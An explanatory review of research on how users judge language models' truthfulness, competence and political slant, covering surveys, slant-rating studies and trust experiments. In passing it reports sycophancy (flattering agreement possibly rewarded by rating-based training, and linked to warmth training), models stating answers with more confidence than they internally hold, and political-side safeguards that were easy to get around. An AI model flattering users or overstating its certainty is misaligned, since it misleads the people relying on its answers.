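# Perceived truthfulness and intelligence in language models: how users judge reliability on political topics

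## What do "intelligent", "accurate", "honest" and "unbiased" mean when said of a language model?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model set up for conversation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, with similar rates among Republicans and Democrats. People who rely on chatbots at work or at home also ask them about politics, and the same person may rate a model as highly capable but still think it untruthful on that subject. Psychologists, political scientists and the people who test models have all studied parts of this, but they use words like "honest" and "unbiased" to mean different things.

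Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot tax questions every week. He can check its answers because tax returns are either accepted or rejected, and after a year he thinks it knows tax law better than most of his colleagues. He then asks it who has paid for the recent tariffs, fairly sure that foreign exporters have. The chatbot answers that American importers and their customers have borne most of the cost. He asks again, gets the same answer with more figures, and concludes that the chatbot is intelligent but dishonest about politics.

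The accountant is invented, but some real users resemble him. Before the 2024 presidential election, Jim Duggan, a businessman in Alabama, used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would not have trusted it with a question about the election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said in ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. Duggan ruled out such questions in advance, whereas the accountant is judging an actual answer, so it is easier to see what went into the accountant's verdict.

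*Accuracy* is the share of a model's checkable claims that are correct. If importers did bear most of the cost, the answer was accurate regardless of what the accountant thought of it. *Honesty* is whether a model asserts what it internally represents as true. An honest model can still be wrong, for instance because its training text is out of date, just as a dishonest one can be right by luck. Showing that the model was dishonest about tariffs would require evidence that its assertions differed from what it represented as true, and an ordinary conversation provides very little such evidence.

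The remaining terms describe the accountant. *Perceived competence* is his judgement that the model is able and knowledgeable, which is most of what people mean when they call a model intelligent. *Perceived truthfulness* is his judgement that it tells the truth, whether or not it is accurate. *Perceived slant* is his judgement that an answer favours one political side. His *prior*, the probability he gave the model's claim before hearing the answer, was low. There was therefore little *agreement*, which is the match between the answer and the view he already held. He judged the model's truthfulness from that lack of agreement, which is nearly all the new evidence he has. He may have done so because a source that asserts improbable things is more likely to be wrong. But he could have reached the same verdict through *motivated reasoning*, which is weighing evidence to protect a belief or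 a group loyalty rather than to find the truth.

"Unbiased" can mean that nobody perceives a slant in a model's answers. It can also mean *even-handedness*, which is treating opposed political positions with equal quality, depth and willingness. An even-handed model may still give an answer that suits one party, because the evidence on some questions supports that party's position.

### Trust as a judgement with parts

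In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, some students were told that an article on atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. When students thought the source was credible, they shifted their opinions more, at least at first, and judged the same text to be fairer. This work led to an account of source credibility with two components, expertise (whether the source is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether it is willing to pass on what it knows). A reader could therefore disbelieve *Pravda* without thinking its editors stupid.

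In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who studied trust in organisations, defined trust as a "willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, describe the three grounds for this willingness. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good rather than serve oneself. Integrity is adherence to principles that fit the truster's own values.

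That last condition matters a good deal in politics. If the accountant thinks the model's builders hold the other side's principles, he has a reason under this definition to rate the model's integrity lower, even if every sentence it produces is correct. A low rating for truthfulness may therefore reflect a difference of values rather than a suspicion that the model is lying.

One part can be present without the others because knowing a thing and saying it are different. Ability is also tied to a domain, so a good record on tax law is little evidence of ability on tariffs. Users also get evidence of each part in a different way. The tax office corrects the accountant's returns, but there is no equivalent check on his views about who paid a tariff. Duggan made much the same distinction when he said that grammar and words were "something that's concrete" and political thought was not.

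Still, people do not separate the parts as neatly as the theory does. Lerman and Dover gave human participants short descriptions of a person, such as a manager, a borrower or a babysitter, and varied whether the description signalled high or low competence, benevolence and integrity. Participants noticed each change, and in the manager scenario they rated the high versions between 1.28 and 1.57 points above the low ones. But their ratings of the three traits were strongly correlated, so a person who seemed more competent also tended to seem kinder and more honest. These participants were judging strangers on paper, and people may judge a chatbot they have used for a year differently. If the pattern does carry over, higher perceived competence should normally raise perceived truthfulness too, and the accountant's split verdict would be an exception that needs explaining.

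### Where a chatbot's answers come from

Benevolence and integrity require intentions, and it is unclear to what extent a language model has any. Much of a user's suspicion of a model could more sensibly be directed at the company behind it, which shapes the model's answers in several ways.

The company first trains the model to predict a very large body of text. It then has people compare or rate candidate answers, and adjusts the model to make the kind of answers they preferred more likely. This rewards answers that raters approve of, which may be inaccurate when raters cannot tell right from wrong or dislike the correct answer. Rewarding approval is therefore one suspected source of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Finally, the company writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model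 receives before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. A system prompt can direct the model to decline voting advice or to present several views, and the company can change it quickly without retraining the model.

AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose the sources the models draw on, as the researcher Rafael Batista points out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), so it is hard to know which biases might shape an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published policies on election answers before the 2026 midterms, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), while Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not. Slant can also come from outside the companies, since campaigns now write web pages specifically for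 chatbots to pick up and repeat, according to the same report.

The slant of a model's answers can also depend on the user's history. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same political questions through their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies then rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale, without being told which answers had drawn on memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small shift, and the analysis is preliminary. The shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited.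 An answer can thus lean to one side even when every statement in it is true and the model asserts nothing it represents as false. This makes slant poor evidence of dishonesty, though it is some evidence about how a model was made.

### Three kinds of political question

A user can fairly expect different things of a model depending on the question. Some political questions, such as the deadline for registering to vote, have a settled factual answer. For these, "reliable" means accurate and up to date, and an election office can confirm the answer.

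NPR saw Claude give registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. The example comes from a study of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of all answers in October 2026. It judged 13.9% of answers on voting logistics outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% liable to mislead a voter. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that a separate comparison with the web version gave similar results. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on elections, found at least one factual error in 32.5% of answers, although the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy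 theories about elections. An accuracy rate depends on the questions asked and the threshold for error, so neither study's figure measures the accuracy of chatbots in general.

A voter who receives the wrong deadline also has no political reason to doubt it. His case is the reverse of the accountant's, because his model is inaccurate but he finds it perfectly truthful.

Other questions are empirical but disputed. "How have the tariffs affected the country?", which the Princeton participants put to ChatGPT, has an answer in principle, but it covers prices, jobs and trade, and each requires an estimate of what would have happened without the tariffs. A marker can check parts of a response, such as a tariff rate, a date or a published price index, but cannot mark the whole response right or wrong. A reliable model gets those parts right, reports the range of competent estimates, and is no more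 confident than the evidence allows. A model can fail by being too sure of a conclusion, even if the conclusion later turns out to be correct, or by presenting two sides as equally well supported when they are not.

Some political questions are about values, such as whether the cost of living should count for more than abortion rights when choosing a senator. Facts can't settle these questions, so "reliable" can only mean describing the candidates' positions accurately and being even-handed. NPR's reporters ran a rough check of even-handedness on five chatbots, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative, while Gemini gave none. The four were thus equally willing to recommend candidates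 to either side. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center objects that a chatbot should not recommend candidates to anyone. Being even-handed doesn't meet this objection, because a model can treat both sides equally while doing something it shouldn't do.

Real questions mix values and facts. "I care most about my cost of living. Who should I vote for?" states a value and raises an empirical question about whose policies would lower prices. People also disagree about which questions are factual and which are matters of opinion. The accountant who asked who paid for the tariffs may have heard the answer as a judgment on whether they were a good idea. Duggan appears to have treated everything political as opinion, although election deadlines are matters of fact. If everything political were opinion, no chatbot could produce truth about an election, and his distrust would follow.

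### How many people ask

Survey estimates of how many people in the United States used AI for election information or tasks in 2026 range from 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the 8% figure, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* reports the higher figure second-hand, from the National Conference on Citizenship and researchers at the Carter Center, who found that 40% had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28%.

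The two surveys counted different things. Pew's 8% are people who say they are using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. The 40% are people who had done at least one of several tasks, which would include people who checked a single date and wouldn't describe themselves as using AI for the election. Timing may also explain some of the gap. In the same account, the share who had used chatbots to learn about candidates rose from 14% to 25% in two weeks, which could be a real increase before polling day but is steep enough to treat with caution. Measuring how much of the gap comes from wording would require a survey that asks the same people both questions. Until someone runs one, the 8% is the better documented figure for deliberate use, and the 40% is at most a loose upper estimate for any use.

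Smaller differences in what is counted also change the figures. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that in August 2025, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely, so the total is 9% or 25% depending on whether rare use counts. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* asked about intentions and found that 15% of registered voters expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. NPR's reports give 42% as the share of chatbot users who search for information with them, but in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 42% is the share of all adults, and the share of users is 86%.

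All of these figures leave out people who never open a chatbot but read the AI summary above their search results. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read such summaries. Many will "just think they Googled something", as the newsletter post *Voters are using AI to fact check* puts it. People who don't know that a model wrote the answer can hardly form a view of the model's honesty.

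Trust is lower than use on most of these measures. About 22% of respondents in the National Conference on Citizenship survey had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that AI would give neutral information about candidates. Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială* summarises a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which only 1% trusted chatbots' answers to political questions, compared with 27% for national news organisations. Trust is a vaguer question than neutrality, because someone who thinks that chatbots get deadlines wrong and someone who thinks that they favour the Democrats could both say they don't trust them.

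## Which models do people see as politically slanted, and how is that measured?

The most detailed evidence on which models Americans see as slanted comes from *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University. They had members of the public judge models' answers because they thought that slant depends partly on who is reading. Other researchers had given models political quizzes and treated the score as the model's slant.

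Researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The topics included the death penalty, school vouchers, gun control and tariffs. Respondents compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). According to Grimmer in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, they said which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. In all, 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each.

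The answers were anonymous, so nobody could call one right-wing just because Musk's company made the model. A user who knows which chatbot they are talking to may judge the same text differently.

The researchers averaged the judgements into a slant score for each model, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. Fox Business reports the scores of two models. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and raters saw its answers as slanted towards the Democrats on 27 topics and unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and raters saw its answers as slanted towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and towards neither on 21.

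If each judgement counts as −1 (Democratic slant), 0 (no slant) or +1 (Republican slant), a score of −0.17 would mean that judgements of a Democratic slant exceeded judgements of a Republican slant by 17 percentage points. At most about 59% of judgements could have been of a Democratic slant, and the share would be lower if many raters saw no slant. On that reading, o3's slant was consistent across topics but far from obvious to every reader.

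OpenAI's models as a group had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. xAI's models came second among both Democrats and Republicans, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. The average scores for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. But Harrison also reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, so a neutral average can hide disagreement among readers.

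Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven companies, but a milder one. The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, and Hall reports the results in his essay *AI's Political Architecture*. This time raters saw the strongest left-leaning slant in xAI's Grok, and Gemini was the only major model they did not place noticeably to the left. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats or independents did, but Democrats still saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models in Hall's comparison. Party thus seems to affect how much slant raters see more than the direction they see it in.

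### What a request for neutrality changed

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Raters saw less slant in these answers and thought they were better. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab. Republicans also said they were more interested in using the models in future, though the researchers call this increase modest.

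Answers about the death penalty illustrate what such an instruction can change. Raters saw an answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. It contained an argument for abolition on the grounds that it "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from one of Google's models included strong arguments on both sides and the fact that the states remain divided.

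Neutral answers also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Readers may have been responding to the second set of arguments or to these cautious words, and the ratings don't separate the two. A company could presumably make its model seem somewhat less slanted by adding hedges and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged.

In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant higher in quality than slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own party. Hall infers that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because people who like an answer may be less likely to call it slanted. The neutrality instruction is better evidence, because the researchers changed the answers and the ratings rose.

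### When a correct answer looks slanted

If the accountant were one of the raters, he might mark the answer he got about tariffs as slanted towards the Democrats. If the answer is correct, his rating shows only that the evidence on this point supports one party's position, and a company that adjusted its model until he stopped complaining would make it less accurate.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, and that people in both parties, as well as independents, saw slant across many topics. The point about values holds for the death penalty, where two people can agree on every statistic and still disagree about what the state may do. It is weaker for tariffs, also among the 30 topics, because whether tariffs are a good policy depends heavily on the factual question of who pays them.

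The Democrats' ratings count against the idea that Republicans were simply objecting to answers they disliked. But a Democrat can recognise an answer as the one her party would give and also believe it is true, so she could rate it as slanted without implying any fault in it.

Hall accepts much of this. He told Harrison that the answers users see as neutral may not be the factually correct ones. He and his colleagues plan to collect ratings on issues where the facts are clear, and he thinks people may see even a plain statement of facts as biased. Without those ratings, the scores are much more informative about questions of value than about disputed facts.

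### The Washington Post test

A year later, Schaul (2026), a journalist at The Washington Post, put the questions from the 2025 study to six newer models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* With personalisation off, he told the models to answer each question in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14-year-old. He then marked for himself whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Business Today give the shares for four of the models.

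| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", did so in 50%. There were about 30 questions, so each is worth roughly three percentage points, and Grok's lean to the left amounts to two questions. Schaul also put every question to every model five times and had an OpenAI model code the answers. Its coding matched his own in 98% of cases, and the percentages changed little.

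Google and OpenAI told Schaul that they could not reproduce his results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that people do not normally use its products this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. Thirty words does leave very little room to present both sides.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong forum post, tests this objection by removing the Post's instructions in stages. With all the instructions in place, the results resembled the Post's. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 62.0% of its answers without the word limit and 34.0% without any of the instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38.0% with all the instructions to 16.7% without the word limit and 9.3% without any. The LessWrong post suggests that the word "essay" in one instruction may invite a one-sided argument, but the differences between individual instructions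 were within the margin of error.

The post then drops questions on which one of the answers has little support even in the party it supposedly belongs to, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. Without these questions, GPT-5.5's share was 15.8% and Claude's was zero. This is a different kind of change because it narrows the Post's set of questions, but the rationale is good. Most Republicans don't favour conquest, so a model that argues only against it is hardly siding with the Democrats. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and under the Post's coding that counted towards Gemini's balance.

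An answer can give both sides and still prefer one, so the post had two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers to the remaining questions more strictly. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, although GPT-5.5 failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration in only 21.1% of its answers. The Post's instructions seem to have caused much of the one-sidedness in its results, but a milder lean, strongest in ChatGPT, seems to have existed without them.

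The reliability of the stricter scores depends on the AI judges. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but checking whether an argument appears is easier than judging which side an answer prefers. Hall found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of real Americans. He makes the same criticism of the even-handedness tests that AI companies score with their own models. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. If the judges in the LessWrong post had the same bias, the 72.6% figure is too high.

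### Questionnaires, and why the methods disagree

The older method is to give a model a political questionnaire and score its answers. For *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers told models to pretend to be American voters and asked them 46 questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 real voters. They then placed models and voters on the same scale using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale on which people's answers differ most. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored on the Democratic side.

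Unlike ratings, this method compares models with the views that voters actually hold, but its questions and format have weaknesses. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, points out that political tests have calibration biases, so a score of zero does not necessarily mark the political centre. He adds that choosing from fixed options differs from what a model does for a typical user. A model told to pretend to be a voter may also be predicting how a typical respondent would answer.

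Refusals also make slant harder to measure. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that most had safeguards against taking sides, which were easy to get around except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Quiz scores for the others may therefore reflect answers that an ordinary user would get only by working around the safeguards. A single score also combines economic and cultural views. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models were markedly more progressive on culture than models whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that a single left-right scale is not enough.

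Grok's political ranking depends heavily on the method used. Raters in 2025 placed xAI's models second furthest to the left, and a few months later placed Grok furthest left. On the voter questionnaire, Grok's models were on average the most conservative, and the Post found that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Different versions account for some of this, since Grok 4.3 is newer than anything the raters saw. But the questionnaire and the first ratings both date from May 2025, so version differences can't be the whole explanation.

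Part of the explanation may be that a questionnaire records only which option a model picks, while a rater judges its reasons, tone and omissions. A model could pick fairly conservative options when forced to choose and still argue bluntly for a liberal position when asked an open question. Nobody seems to have tested whether Grok does this. A test would need to apply all three methods to the same version of Grok, using the same questions.

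Averaging a model's answers can show whether it consistently leans towards one party, but the average is a poor guide to whether a voter who asks one question will hear both sides. In the Post's test, 73% of Grok's answers gave only one side, not far from ChatGPT's 83%. Grok's one-sided answers were split between left and right, so their average would be close to neutral. Gemini's average would also be close to neutral, but because it usually gave both sides.

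The Post's labels depend on one reporter's view of which positions are left-leaning, applied consistently, while the 2025 scores average the views of thousands of people who may define slant differently. Schaul describes those people as nationally representative, but Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* describes them as Americans who used AI. If the second description is right, the scores may not represent the views of people who don't use AI.

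None of the three methods tests whether a model's answers are true. Raters found Alibaba's answer on the death penalty slanted even though it contained almost nothing checkable, and an answer that gives both sides can contain a false statistic on each. Gemini's 93% and ChatGPT's 80% are therefore not evidence of whether their answers were accurate.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That figure is harder to use because it combines three faults, so an accurate answer with poorly chosen sources would count as failing.

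### Trust by party

Republicans see more slant in chatbots' answers than Democrats do, but recent polls suggest they are not more hostile to chatbots. However, the polls that break down results by party mostly ask about AI in general rather than about trust in chatbots.

In late February and early March, an NBC News poll asked 1,000 registered voters whether they viewed AI positively or negatively (reported in Newsmax's *Poll*, 2026). Republicans split evenly, with 33% positive and 33% negative. Independents were 26% positive and 48% negative, and Democrats were 20% positive and 56% negative. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in a survey from the first days of October. Republicans were again more favourable than Americans overall.

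In NBC's poll, 26% of all voters viewed AI positively, compared with 46% in Navigator's, but these figures don't show that AI became much more popular. More than a quarter of NBC's respondents were neither positive nor negative, compared with fewer than a tenth of Navigator's, which suggests that the questions gave respondents different options for not taking a side. The party gap is more credible because it appears in both polls.

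A Republican can see a slant in ChatGPT's political answers and still like AI. People's opinions of AI also depend on concerns about jobs, which the pollsters behind the NBC survey identified as a major worry, and possibly on the Trump administration's enthusiasm for the technology. A Democrat who dislikes AI for those reasons may have no complaint about its political answers. On neutrality specifically, Westwood told Schaul that both Democrats and Republicans distrust AI and keep it "at arm's length from their votes".

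Even a poll question about trust in a chatbot can partly measure support for the president. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), a question from 5 October, is about a chatbot "run by the federal government" and its answers on government services. Two people with the same opinion of chatbots could answer it differently because one of them voted for the president. To be comparable with the slant ratings, a poll would need to ask people in each party whether they trust a named chatbot's facts about politics and, separately, whether they think it favours a side.

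## What do people go by when they cannot check an answer?

The accountant cannot check who paid for the tariffs, but he can go by the answer itself, the chatbot's record on other subjects, and his own opinion about tariffs. The main experiments on the first two asked about topics such as trivia, nutrition and biology, where people have little reason to prefer one answer to another, so they are a fair guide to how he would treat an answer if he had no opinion about tariffs.

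### Confident wording and long explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from the text alone. Each of 301 people in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

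The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which chatbots don't normally display. On a multiple-choice question, internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option relative to the others. The researchers then scored people and models on calibration and discrimination.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so answers that someone rates at 70% should be right about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. For example, a chatbot might answer ten questions and get six right. If Anna gives every answer a 60% chance of being correct, she is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help her decide which answers to use. If Ben gives the six right answers 95% and the four wrong ones 85%, he discriminates perfectly but is far too trusting, because he thinks even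 the wrong answers are probably right.

To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted estimates into bands, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Anna's error is zero. Ben is 5 points too low on the right answers and 85 points too high on the wrong ones, so his error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 85, or 37 points. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ben scores 1. Anna's estimates are all the same, so she scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

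In a study by Steyvers and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, while people who read the models' explanations scored about 0.6. People were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions this was mostly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

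Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to asking easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But this doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who thought they knew a subject well were no better at it than the others.

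In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Participants were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty. They also trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and trusted answers with long explanations the most. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for the short ones. But the explanations did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 0.54 on this measure with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to be meaningful.

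Length was a bad guide to accuracy, but confident wording can be a good one if it matches the model's internal confidence. When the researchers kept only the ratings where wording and confidence matched, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. People can evidently make use of phrases like "I am not sure", but the models' default explanations included too few of them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training on human ratings may reward long, convincing explanations because raters like them. Or, once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words may be ones that support it.

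If a model gives an answer a 46% chance of being correct but states it as fact, it overstates its confidence, which is at least close to dishonesty. Users cannot see this, because the answer can read exactly like one to which the model gives a 99% chance.

Better wording didn't improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. They could tell when to doubt the model but had no better answer to use instead. In politics, people usually have their own opinion to use instead. If the chatbot had told the accountant that it wasn't sure who paid for the tariffs, he would probably have gone on believing that foreign exporters did.

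Hedging may have made the neutral answers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study seem fairer, but it could also make users less sure that an answer is correct.

All three models are old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently, so the size of the gaps may have changed. The effect of length depends on readers rather than on the model, so it is more likely to have lasted.

Good prose doesn't always earn more trust, though. In July 2023, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (*Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, 2023) showed 606 people short encyclopedia entries on subjects such as malware and the US Senate, half from Wikipedia and half written by GPT-3.5. Readers found the model's entries clearer and more engaging, but rated the two kinds about equally competent and trustworthy. It also made little difference whether an entry appeared on a Wikipedia page, in a ChatGPT window or as plain text. The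 similar trust ratings were roughly warranted, since the researchers had found no major mistakes in the model's entries.

### Competence and warmth

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied how competent and how warm a chatbot appeared. The researchers recruited 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, with an average age of 21, and 58 of them took part in this experiment. Each discussed one topic (biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships) with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's competence and warmth separately to minimal, medium or maximal, giving nine combinations. Every participant had two exchanges with each combination and then rated it on seven-point scales.

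The table gives the average change in each rating when the researchers raised competence or warmth from minimal to maximal.

| Rating | More competence | More warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Human-likeness | no significant change | +1.31 |
| Perceived competence | +2.97 | +0.40 |
| Perceived warmth | +0.86 | +2.83 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did, with a standardised effect of 0.72. The last two rows show that participants noticed the changes in warmth about as clearly as the changes in competence, so warmth's smaller effect on trust wasn't just because it was harder to notice. A chatbot that seemed more competent also seemed kinder, which is a milder version of what Lerman and Dover found with human strangers.

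Trust rose by 1.97 points between minimal and medium competence, but by only 0.34 between medium and maximal. The chatbots people use every day are presumably well above the minimum, so making them seem more competent may do little for trust.

The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether participants were right to trust the more competent versions. The hidden instructions linked competence to confidence as well as to intelligence and skill. A chatbot set to maximal competence may have given better answers, which would make trusting it more sensible, or it may only have sounded surer. Participants also answered a single question about how much they trusted the AI, and some may have been thinking more about its usefulness than its truthfulness.

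Warmth looks like a worse cue. Friendliness doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, and Kadambi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title says that training models to be warm makes them less reliable and more sycophantic. If that holds generally, users who trust friendly chatbots a little more are giving the extra trust to less reliable ones.

The other 57 participants talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. Instructing the chatbot to share the user's feelings had no effect on trust, while instructing it to understand the user's point of view raised trust by about half a point. The instruction to understand also raised perceived competence by 0.80 but perceived understanding by only 0.31, so the chatbot may have gained trust mainly because it seemed more capable.

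Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and similarly found that perceived expertise was the strongest predictor of overall trust in ChatGPT, while human-likeness didn't predict it. One student said that ChatGPT's attempts to seem human made her feel she was "being tricked". Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than those who used it less often (3.43 versus 2.85 on a five-point scale). Good experiences may have built their trust, or people who already trusted it may have used it more.

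### Admitting a mistake

When people learn that a chatbot was wrong, what happens next can affect how competent and truthful they think it is. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), participants made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew and then discussed health with it. Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group read a correction on a web page, another received it from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third received it from Drew. The researchers recruited 120 people, 40 for each group, although their statistics imply that they analysed 102.

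The three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts. But people whose correction came from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 in the expert group and 4.76 in the web page group. They also rated its expertise higher, at 5.52 compared with 4.72 and 4.78. These differences are medium-sized, at about 0.6 standard deviations.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't quite show this, because nobody rated Drew before the error came out and no group saw the error go uncorrected. Drew may have lost some credibility in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself.

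The expertise ratings may also have a simpler explanation, that people give credit to whichever chatbot explains the right answer. To correct itself, Drew had to explain the evidence and answer the participant's reasoning, so people in that group saw it display knowledge that the other groups never saw. When Dr. Kerry gave the correction, participants rated its expertise at 5.59, almost the same as Drew's 5.52.

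The trustworthiness ratings are harder to explain this way, and participants' comments suggest that they were judging Drew's motives. One wrote that its willingness to check its own statements made it "appear more honest". In the expert group, however, one participant decided that Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". This participant had seen Drew make one mistake about health, which is much weaker evidence of lying than of ignorance.

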